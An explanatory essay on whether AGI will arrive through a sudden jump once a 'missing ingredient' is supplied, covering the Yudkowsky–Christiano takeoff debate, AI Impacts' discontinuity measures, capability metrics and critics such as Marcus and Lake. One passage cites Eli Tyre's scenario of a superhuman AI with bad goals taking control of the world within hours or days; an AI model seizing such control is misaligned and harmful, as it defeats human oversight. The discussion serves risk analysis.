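# Claimed missing ingredients for AGI and what followed when each arrived

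## The missing-piece argument for a sudden jump

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, on text from books, websites and other sources. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. A trained network writes by producing a likely fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. With further training, the same network can answer questions, write software or operate other programs.

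Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that could do, or learn to do, the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ in how much they require. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes one based on learning: an AGI could master a great variety of fields, including ones nobody had prepared it for. Critics have long named missing ingredients, abilities that AI lacked and would need to reach AGI, such as common sense, step-by-step reasoning or the use of a computer. Some of these have since arrived.

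It matters a lot whether the remaining ingredients will arrive in jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, links a jump to two dangers: one party could gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and a single release could matter more than any other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for gradual progress instead, on the grounds that time during the transition to very powerful AI is worth more than time before it.

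A jump, or discontinuity, is progress well above the past trend. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. Fast growth alone is not a jump, because a quantity that doubles every few months may still be on its old trend. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. Anyone who expects one from AI therefore needs a reason why AI should be different.

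### The argument premise by premise

The missing-piece argument offers such a reason. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems already surpass people at some abilities.
2. Useful work calls for several abilities together, and a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another.
3. Present systems lack one of the necessary abilities.
4. Whoever supplies that ability therefore releases the value of all the others at once.

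In a toy model of this argument, usefulness is the product of three abilities, U = a × b × c, where 1 is the human level of each. A system with ten times human knowledge (a = 10), ten times human speed (b = 10) and no capacity to learn on the job (c = 0) has a usefulness of 0. Raising c to 1 increases its usefulness to 100, without stopping at 1, the level of an ordinary worker.

The same formula shows that the three premises don't imply a sudden jump. If c rises from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1, usefulness rises to 1 and then to 10, so people have a merely useful system for a while before they have an overwhelming one. The conclusion also requires that either the missing ability arrives all at once or small amounts of it are useless, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

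Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, makes the argument by contrasting two worlds. In the first, the present recipe (pre-train a network on internet text, then train it further by reward on tasks whose answers a computer can check) needs no new insight. Models climb from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer, a senior developer and eventually a leading researcher. The climb might be very quick, but without skipping any levels. In the second, the recipe lacks something, perhaps a way for a model to keep learning after its release. When somebody thinks of the last piece and tries it, the first AGI is "born superhuman", with encyclopaedic knowledge, an enormous working memory and superhuman speed. Tyre thinks that such a system, if it had bad goals, could go from the laboratory to control of the world within hours or days.

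The two scenarios also need different policies. Governments can see and regulate the huge data centres needed for progress through scale, but they have much less to inspect if progress comes from one researcher's idea.

### Four forms of the argument

People who make the argument disagree about what the last piece would be like. In the most ambitious version, it is a *secret sauce*, a large conceptual breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes this as a single key insight that takes AI from mere pattern matching to true intelligence, with no gradual progress in between. One reason to believe in such an insight is that evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly. Another is that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, most of which has nothing to do with the brain, and this limits how much design a mind needs before it starts to learn.

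The economist Robin Hanson has long rejected this view. He holds that most innovation consists of small gains, and he has asked believers for data showing that AI software advances in bigger steps than other software. He grants that a small team might get far ahead if one or two insights could create a very general system and nobody saw that coming. AI Impacts adds that society has invented many simple things before, yet jumps have remained rare.

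A *missing gear* may be only a small design tweak, but the rest of the machine does little without it. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, uses this possible smallness to distinguish the gear from the secret sauce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, has remarked that removing a few gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, argues that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as an ordinary professor's. An improvement in AI equivalent to the difference between the two men might therefore take only a few tweaks, which a small project could find first by luck. The wiki quotes Yudkowsky sometimes describing a missing gear and sometimes a deep insight.

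At a *payoff threshold*, ability rises smoothly but its value leaps once it passes some level, with no new component required. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve little by little until one of them can reach the next island. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction could grow only if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, was above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

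The last form of the argument rests on *uneven skills*. A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job, so by then it will be far better than people at some parts. Self-driving cars that are safe enough for the road everywhere might already be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when such cars became common. AI Impacts answers that people rarely have to hand over a whole job at once. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could drive, so navigation will show no jump. AI Impacts admits that this answer has a limit, since a driver cannot combine a computer's speed with human steering.

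### Chimpanzees and humans

Advocates of the missing-piece argument cite evolution as evidence. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do. He took this to suggest "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added", but he called it only a light suggestion and immediately qualified it. The two lineages split long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of a cascade of adaptations. Evolution also could not literally have added a missing gear to a finished machine, because every ancestor had to work as an animal without it.

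His post from a week earlier had already sketched such a cascade. Modelling other animals' minds improved self-modelling, which supported language, which brought politics, which rewarded wit. In that account, each ingredient made the next more likely, but no single one unlocked the value of the rest. The account therefore supports the missing-piece argument less than the phrase about the last gear suggests.

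*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the case in terms of size. It points out that human brains have no special engineering module, and that the main large-scale difference from chimpanzee brains is that they are three or four times larger. Language models have grown by much more than that, from about 1.5 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3, without a comparable jump in ability. The page acknowledges that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. Perhaps a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece, including long-term memory and continual learning.

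### Does a worse version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued against the idea that the decisive ability arrives all at once. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, succeeded Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already be transforming the world when AGI itself arrived. To make "slow takeoff" testable, he proposed that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

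He also has an answer to the chimpanzee example. Natural selection never favoured chimpanzees that were good at science or engineering, so their uselessness at both reveals little about how hard a half-way version would be to build. Developers do select for usefulness, so they would look early for any change that made a system much more useful, and would accept a crude form of it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* challenges this argument. Chimpanzees have good memories and good social skills but seriously lack the cultural skills, such as language and teaching, that set off the human ascent. A simple and powerful change can therefore go unused for a long time, and it is an open question whether developers will try every such change as soon as they could.

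Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the effect. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower, and that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He argued that, whatever natural selection was selecting for, humans are proof that a modest change to some designs can open a huge range of new fields. He also doubted that early AI would noticeably raise world output, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy hold back the economy more than a shortage of intelligence does.

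Christiano attributed the awkward cases to low investment. When few people work on a problem, a small group can make several advances before anyone else notices. He expected AI to be a vast industry by the time it mattered, with few easy advances left for one team to find. He and Yudkowsky then disagreed about a new example, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared in a single day at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but thought it was still nearly useless. His question about any new technique was whether its first version comes before or after the point at which it would be a very big deal. He thought it usually comes somewhat before, and improves from there.

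This seems the better way to frame the dispute, because dates and usage can settle it case by case. Neither man was certain, and Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%. Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down its curve of returns on investment and state which curves history has already ruled out.

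A commenter replying to Tyre applied Christiano's point to single techniques. Someone first invents a poor version of a new method, which improves a little on existing ones, and then others make better versions. His example was the reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He thought it was arguably the largest public breakthrough of its period, but still very continuous, with a prototype inside OpenAI by November 2023, long before the first release. Laboratories also test new ideas at small scale, which smooths progress, although their occasional very large training runs can make it jumpier. Though sceptical of a sudden jump, he gave perhaps a 10% chance that a big breakthrough would lead from well below very powerful AI to very powerful AI within a month. He gave perhaps 40% to a milder story, in which very powerful AI emerges while a shift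 in methods less than a year old has made progress substantially faster for a while.

Others deny that just one piece is missing. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* includes the view that a very strong mind needs a collection of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very rich search. Several factors in the toy formula would then be at or near zero, and supplying one of them would raise the result very little.

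### What happens when a threshold is worth a fortune

AI Impacts gives an economic reply to the argument from payoff thresholds. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500, though extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. A maker who reached 500 could charge a hundred times the old price, so the gun would be worth pursuing even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce.

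Suppose the ordinary gun is worth 1 and the fast gun 100. If makers can first build the fast gun for 98, it is worth 2 more than it costs. As they learn to build it for 80, then 50, then 20, that gain grows to 20, 50 and 80. The speed of guns has jumped from 100 to 500 in one step, while value for money has risen gradually. On this reasoning, jumps should be more common in technical measures than in the economic measures that people care about, which is the opposite of what the payoff-threshold argument requires.

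AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not know how well history supports it. Nuclear weapons fit the theory, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The reasoning also depends on makers knowing where the threshold is, a difficulty raised on Issa Rice's wiki. A gun maker who knows the threshold is 500 will spend accordingly. But a laboratory that does not know how good a model's memory must be before customers trust it with a month's work cannot calculate what to spend, and may cross the threshold cheaply by accident.

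One variant of the argument places the threshold at human ability, on the grounds that a system slightly better than people earns far more than one slightly worse. But AI Impacts notes that people differ widely in skill and that how machines compare with them varies by task. Machines would therefore pass the threshold at different times in thousands of separate cases.

### Predictions for an ingredient that has arrived

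These positions differ in what they lead one to expect when somebody supplies an ingredient that critics had called essential.

| View | Before arrival | Test scores at arrival | Usefulness at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sauce | Little of value | Jump, traceable to one discovery | Jumps |
| Missing gear | Strong parts, weak whole | Jump out of proportion to the change | Jumps |
| Payoff threshold | Rising scores, little use | Stay on trend | Jumps |
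| Uneven skills | People keep the job | Overall scores may stay on trend | Jumps where the machine was already ahead |
| Christiano and AI Impacts | Poor, partial or costly versions in some use | Mostly near the trend | Goes on rising, perhaps faster |

A steady rise in usefulness after one ingredient arrives does not refute the missing-piece argument outright, since its defender can reply that another ingredient is still missing, and a product with two zeros stays at zero when only one is replaced. But if usefulness was already growing before the ingredient arrived, then no necessary factor was at zero for the work in question, and the strict multiplicative model never held there. The defender then has to limit the argument to work where AI still does nothing useful. Tyre's example was of this kind. It was open-ended scientific discovery, where a system would have to do the whole cycle of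 posing, testing and building on ideas by itself.

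## Dating an arrival and measuring what changed

The rival views make different predictions about what happens when an ingredient arrives. Testing them requires a date for the arrival and a measure of usefulness before and after it. Both require judgment, and a careless choice of either can decide the result in advance.

### Four dates for one arrival

The *first demonstration* of an ingredient comes when someone shows a system doing the thing, perhaps only once in ten attempts and under favourable conditions. The ingredient *passes a test* when a system reaches a score that someone named beforehand. Setting the target in advance prevents enthusiasts from picking a test the system already passes and critics from repeatedly switching to a harder one. *General release* is the day ordinary customers can use it. *Dependable use* begins when people rely on it for routine work without checking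 every result.

In a hypothetical case, critics in 2029 say that AI cannot plan. They propose a test in which an AI must book 100 complete trips, with flights, hotels and visas, and get half of them right.

| Date | Event | Trips booked correctly | Customers' trips that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2030 | First demonstration | 10% | 0 |
| June 2031 | Test passed | 50% | 0 |
| January 2032 | General release | 70% | 2 million |
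| September 2033 | Dependable use | 98% | 10 million |

An analyst who dates the arrival to general release compares December 2031 with January 2032, sees bookings rise from zero to 2 million, and reports a jump. Another dates it to the first demonstration and sees an ability that took three and a half years to mature. If he looks only at the first year, he may conclude that planning made no difference. A third dates it to dependable use and finds that millions of people were already using the system and that usefulness was rising well before that date.

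The time between the first demonstration and dependable use is the best single guide to whether the ability itself came suddenly. The jump in bookings in January 2032 mostly reflects the company's decision to open to the public.

### Years of past progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to measure a jump in years of past progress. The researcher fits a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records, divides the new gain by the yearly rate, and subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The subtraction ensures that a record that merely catches up with the trend after a long pause does not count as a discontinuity.

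Computer chess is a good example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and rated them on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. Its top program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984 and 2935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of about 57 points a year. A year later the leader was Deep Rybka 3, at 3238. That 303-point gain equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed. This probably explains why AI Impacts' page about AGI gives the jump as a bit over five years, dated 2007, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* gives four years, dated 2008.

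Even four years may overstate the jump. The association introduced faster computers at the same time as the new program, and the average program on its list gained about 120 points. Subtracting those points reduces the jump to roughly two years of progress. The top rating then barely moved for five years on the same computers. By the end of 2013 it was 3241, slightly below the old trend, so the most striking jump in a very regular series was progress that came early.

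AI Impacts looks for jumps equal to at least ten years' progress. Its page on AGI counts these as large discontinuities, but its later work calls ten years "substantial" and reserves "large" for a hundred. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that also clearly broke with a well-established trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the present era of AI, did not reach ten years, although the comparison uses only two years of earlier contest results.

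A new ingredient can also change the pace of progress without causing a jump, so an analyst who looks only for a jump on the day it arrives can miss most of its effect. The first jet-propelled car did not bring a ten-year jump in the land speed record, but soon afterward the record began to rise by 164 miles per hour each year, up from 1.8 before.

AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero, because they all jump on the first day. The number of scooters of a given brand, for example, goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts argues that if the new thing matters, some broader measure that was already rising should jump too. In the invented case, that measure would be the cost of arranging a trip by any means.

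### Test scores, the ECI and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat and allows comparison across models, but it covers a narrow ability, and developers can train towards it. Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect unequal gains in ability. Scores usually rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, where the same improvement that takes one model from 50% to 73% takes a better one only from 95% to 98%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes them.

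The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's answer to this. It combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

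A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so the index can compare old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that estimated capability rises linearly over time, although the method uses no information about dates. A linear trend makes departures from it easier to spot.

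The index has weaknesses. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so a ten-point gap low on the scale need not equal a ten-point gap higher up. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows that a model's score depends on which benchmarks are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to placing people and models on a single scale, since some tests are trivial for people and hard for models.

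ECI scores are also imprecise. OpenAI's o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The width of that interval equals about four months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. At the same rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the distance between the two reference models. The ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges, but in AI even a jump of one or two years would be remarkable.

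A time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete instead of their difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A time horizon is easier to relate to work than an index score, but a model that fails half the time needs close supervision, and the horizon at 80% success is much shorter. The tasks also have to be scored automatically, which excludes a lot of office work. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, the estimate depends on guesswork about longer tasks.

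Time horizons can also jump when the underlying ability improves only slightly. Suppose a long task consists of one-hour steps, each of which must succeed. A model that is 90% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing about 6.6 hours of work. At 95% the figure is 13.5 hours, and at 99% it is 69. This is only a toy model, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but it shows how a payoff threshold can arise without any new component. According to the forum essay, a shared flaw in measurement could explain why ECI and time horizons both sped up in 2024, so the two measures may not be independent evidence.

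### Users, revenue and randomised trials

Measures of use are closer to what the missing-piece argument is about. The number of users shows how many people found a product worth trying. But someone who asks one question a week adds as much to that number as someone who works with the system all day, and a free launch can add millions of users without any change in the system's ability.

Revenue measures what people will pay, so it filters out idle curiosity, but it depends on price as well as use. If a company cuts its price by three quarters and use triples, revenue falls by a quarter. Companies also tend to quote annualised revenue, often one month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates the year's revenue if that month was unusually good.

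A randomised trial answers a narrower question more reliably. Researchers randomly choose who works with an AI system, or which tasks allow it, and compare the results. The best-known trials involve programmers. Random assignment keeps keen or able workers from skewing the results by choosing the tool themselves. However, trials are slow, and companies may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. One trial also measures the benefit at only a single date. To show that an ingredient caused a jump, researchers would need similar trials before and after its arrival, with similar workers and tasks.

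### Converting a technique into training compute

Some ingredients, such as a web browser or a prompt that asks for step-by-step working, can be added to an existing model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by asking how much extra training compute, meaning calculation spent on training, would have done the same job. In principle the measurement has four steps:

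1. Train a model with compute C and record its performance.
2. Add the technique and record the better performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the technique would perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Toolformer, for example, is a language model of modest size trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those questions, the tools therefore helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. They did not significantly improve its translation, even though one of them was a translator.

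Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps), choosing among several answers, and better data for further training.

| Kind | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
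| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on two sets of maths problems; less on other maths tests | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches among possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| Choosing answers | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on maths problems | 200 times |
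| Better data | Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on two easier tests; over 67 on two harder ones | Unchanged |
| Better data | InstructGPT, trained on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on three other tests; little or none on many | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5. The further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although the cost of running the system sometimes rose steeply.

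These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the results of one paper per technique. Inventors may publish the tests on which their method does best, and some of the larger models in the comparisons were trained on too little text for their size, which makes the techniques look better than they were. The gains from chain of thought were smaller with newer models. One way of fitting the cleaned-text results, with majority voting added, gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, which the paper treats as implausible. The InstructGPT figure of 3,900 comes from human preferences, which the model was trained directly to satisfy. The gains probably do not multiply when techniques are combined.

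The measure also fails in the cases that best support the missing-piece argument. If a model of any size cannot do a task without tools, no amount of compute matches the technique, and the ratio is undefined. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agents. AI Impacts' measure is also undefined when the earlier rate of progress is zero.

Later work has narrowed some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested the idea that some improvements help only in large models while others help at every size, by training a small version of GPT-2 with and without particular improvements.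 If the idea is right, a gain measured at one scale is a poor guide to the gain at another.

Such gains can be converted into years of progress in methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The estimates cluster around a three- to fourfold reduction each year. At the threefold rate, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress, and a ten-year jump would need a gain of about 59,000-fold. Even InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain equals seven and a half years. These figures overstate the jumps because developers were also using more compute each year, which made the full trend steeper.

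The measured effect of an arrival depends heavily on the baseline. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the AI-risk institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, found that the least compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. On that trend, a tenfold gain takes only seven to ten months. But the estimate includes training after the initial run, and its period includes the first reasoning models, so it already contains some of the progress that reasoning brought and cannot serve as the trend before those models arrived.

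### Several changes at once

Rybka and faster chess computers arrived together, and AI products routinely combine changes in the same way. A company may release a larger model with new tools, more training and a better interface on the same day. The cleanest way to isolate one ingredient's effect is to run the same model with and without it. Even this test cannot always separate the effect of the ingredient from that of the model's size. Chain of thought usually helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. In such cases the technique and the size are both necessary, and a sharp gain may show when models became big enough to use an existing idea.

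Price cuts also make it hard to measure a new ability's effect. If use doubles in the month when the ability arrives and the price halves, the price cut may account for the whole increase. Release timing can make steady progress look abrupt, because a company may improve a system privately for months and then release the whole gain in a day. OpenAI released its first reasoning models to the public in September 2024, about ten months after its November 2023 prototype.

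Tests that are too easy or too hard can give a misleading picture of progress. A model that already scores 97% on a test has almost no room to show a jump. Researchers then write a harder test on which every current model scores near zero, and the first system to do moderately well on it seems like a sudden advance. Running older models on the new test, and the new model on several older tests, gives a better idea of whether ability jumped or earlier gains were too small for the new test to measure.

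## What critics said was missing, up to 2022

A statement such as "AI cannot reason" can contain three separate claims, and the same evidence rarely settles all of them. Take GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Given a text about six frogs on a log, two of which leave while three more join, it put the number left at seventeen, as the psychologist Gary Marcus reported in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). From that failure a critic might conclude any of the following:

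- GPT-2 cannot keep count. This is an absence claim, and it stays true of GPT-2 even if next year's model counts perfectly.
- No network of this kind will ever count reliably without a new mechanism, however much text it reads. This mechanism claim fails if a larger network of the same kind learns to count.
- A model that can count will suddenly be far more useful. This jump claim fails if counting arrives and usefulness stays on its earlier trend.

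A critic can hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone might well think that counting needs new machinery but is worth very little.

Many researchers each focused on one missing ingredient. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called for common sense in 1959. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called for systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. In 1990, Stevan Harnad called for grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Later, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller focused on meaning, Yoshua Bengio on deliberate reasoning, François Chollet on learning new rules, and Yann LeCun on world models. Hubert Dreyfus, Gary Marcus, and a group of cognitive scientists around Brenden Lake made broader critiques.

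### Dreyfus on rules

Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised AI from 1965 onwards in works such as *Alchemy and AI* and *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI programs of the time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argued that human skill depends largely on know-how, which people acquire by having bodies and living in the world, and that rules cannot capture it. A good cook, for instance, may know when a sauce is ready without being able to explain how.

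This was a mechanism claim about rule-based programs. It doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, which learn from examples without hand-written rules. Dreyfus also didn't propose a component that would fix the programs he criticised, so his critique contains no jump claim.

### Lake and colleagues on learning like a person

By 2016 the leading method was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) named five main ingredients that such networks mostly lacked.

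Intuitive physics includes the expectation that objects persist and move along smooth paths, which infants have at two months. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. For example, someone who watches a skilled player avoid the birds in a video game can infer that the birds are dangerous without hitting one. Compositionality means building new ideas from known parts, as when a person sees an unfamiliar vehicle as wheels, a platform and handlebars. Causality means modelling how something came about, for example by treating a written letter as a series of pen strokes. Learning to learn means using experience with earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

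The critics' main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network from the AI company DeepMind practised for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional player in the comparison, yet scored less than 10% of the human level. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but after two hours of play the first of these was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random moves. Two of the critics watched two minutes of expert play and then beat the professional's average score within about 20 minutes. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

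The other test used handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. After training on five alphabets, the best neural networks misclassified 23% of new characters they had seen only once, compared with 4% for people. A program that Lake had built with two other researchers matched people on this task by combining compositionality, causality and learning to learn. So a working version of these three ingredients already existed in 2016. It brought a large gain, but only on handwriting, which fits Christiano's view that limited versions come first.

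Lake and colleagues said plainly that most learning systems lacked these ingredients, and certainly did not have all of them together. They were much more guarded about how a system could acquire them, and were "agnostic" about whether the ingredients had to be built in or could be learned. Other researchers had objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. They suggested that enough earlier training might close the gap. Lake and colleagues agreed that people's experience mattered, but doubted that data and computing power would suffice. They reasoned that evolution can change the design of a brain, whereas ordinary training only adjusts the strengths of connections within a fixed design. Building the ingredients through such training "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

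Developers of large language models later pursued much the same hope that Lake and colleagues had doubted. They also took the ingredients in a different order, starting from text. Lake and colleagues considered language essential but gave it little space, because children have intuitive physics and psychology before they master language.

### Marcus's ten limits of 2018

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten problems with the method:

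1. It needs too much data. Someone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can immediately say who has one. Deep learning works best with thousands of examples or more, and had no way to learn from a definition.
2. It learns shallowly and transfers little. A program trained on the game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
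3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as one clause inside another.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. Programs could find an answer stated in a passage, but did far worse when they had to combine sentences or draw on background knowledge.
5. It is not transparent. A doctor cannot tell from millions of parameters why a network reached a diagnosis.
6. It does not combine well with prior knowledge. Researchers who trained a network to predict whether towers would fall gave it no laws of physics. Marcus also put common sense here, with questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.
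7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation. Children's height and vocabulary increase together, but growing taller doesn't teach anyone words.
8. It presumes a largely stable world. Marcus feared a repeat of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season.
9. Its answers are not fully trustworthy. Image programs had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
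10. It is difficult to engineer with. Developers can get a system to work in some circumstances but can't easily guarantee that it will work in others.

Some of these missing ingredients could never arrive on a particular day, because transparency and ease of engineering are properties of a technology, and the need for data is a matter of degree.

Marcus traced many of the problems to a single weakness, which he had found in experiments in 1997. The small networks he trained could fill in gaps between their examples but could not go beyond them. He trained them to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. They copied some new even numbers correctly but turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110), because no training example had ended in 1. Adding units and layers did not help.

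Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so the list consists mostly of claims about what deep learning lacked in 2018. After the list, Marcus wrote that he saw no general solution "within deep learning" to the problem of going beyond the training examples, and concluded that AGI would require other techniques as well. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many and combine it with symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and variables.

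### Marcus's four-part programme of 2020

Two years later Marcus proposed a programme with four parts: a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. The hybrid would combine a network that learns from examples with operations on variables. A rule such as y = x + 2 works for every number, even one that nobody has tried. The knowledge would include abstract, causal facts, such as that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle of any size or colour. GPT-2 had predicted that water from a broken bottle would probably roll.

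A cognitive model is an internal record of what exists in a situation, which the system updates as things change and uses to reason. Marcus gave GPT-2 a sentence about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, and asked where they were. It replied "at my mom's house". The answer was a place, as the question required, but GPT-2 had not tracked where the clothes were.

Marcus aimed for what he called robust AI, which applies its knowledge reliably across many problems, as an ordinary adult would. He considered this less ambitious than AGI. His central claim was that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding them. He granted that more data and better network designs were worth having, but thought the field needed a more fundamental rethink.

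This mechanism claim is harder to test than the one from 2018, though it sounds stronger. Marcus required only "something analogous" to explicit models, and he counted Google Search and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as existing hybrids. AlphaGo qualified because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. By this broad definition, a language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic is also a hybrid, and its success would support Marcus's claim. The claim would be seriously challenged only if a network without any such additions became reliable in unfamiliar situations, and even then the two sides could argue over whether it had formed internal models.

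### Did anyone forecast a jump?

None of these authors forecast a sudden jump in usefulness. Lake and colleagues came fairly close to one premise of the missing-piece argument, because they thought the ingredients reinforce one another. For example, learning to learn should work better in a system that already represents parts and causes. They believed integrating the ingredients would make AI "significantly more powerful", but they didn't say how quickly, and their examples were more about learning speed than economic value.

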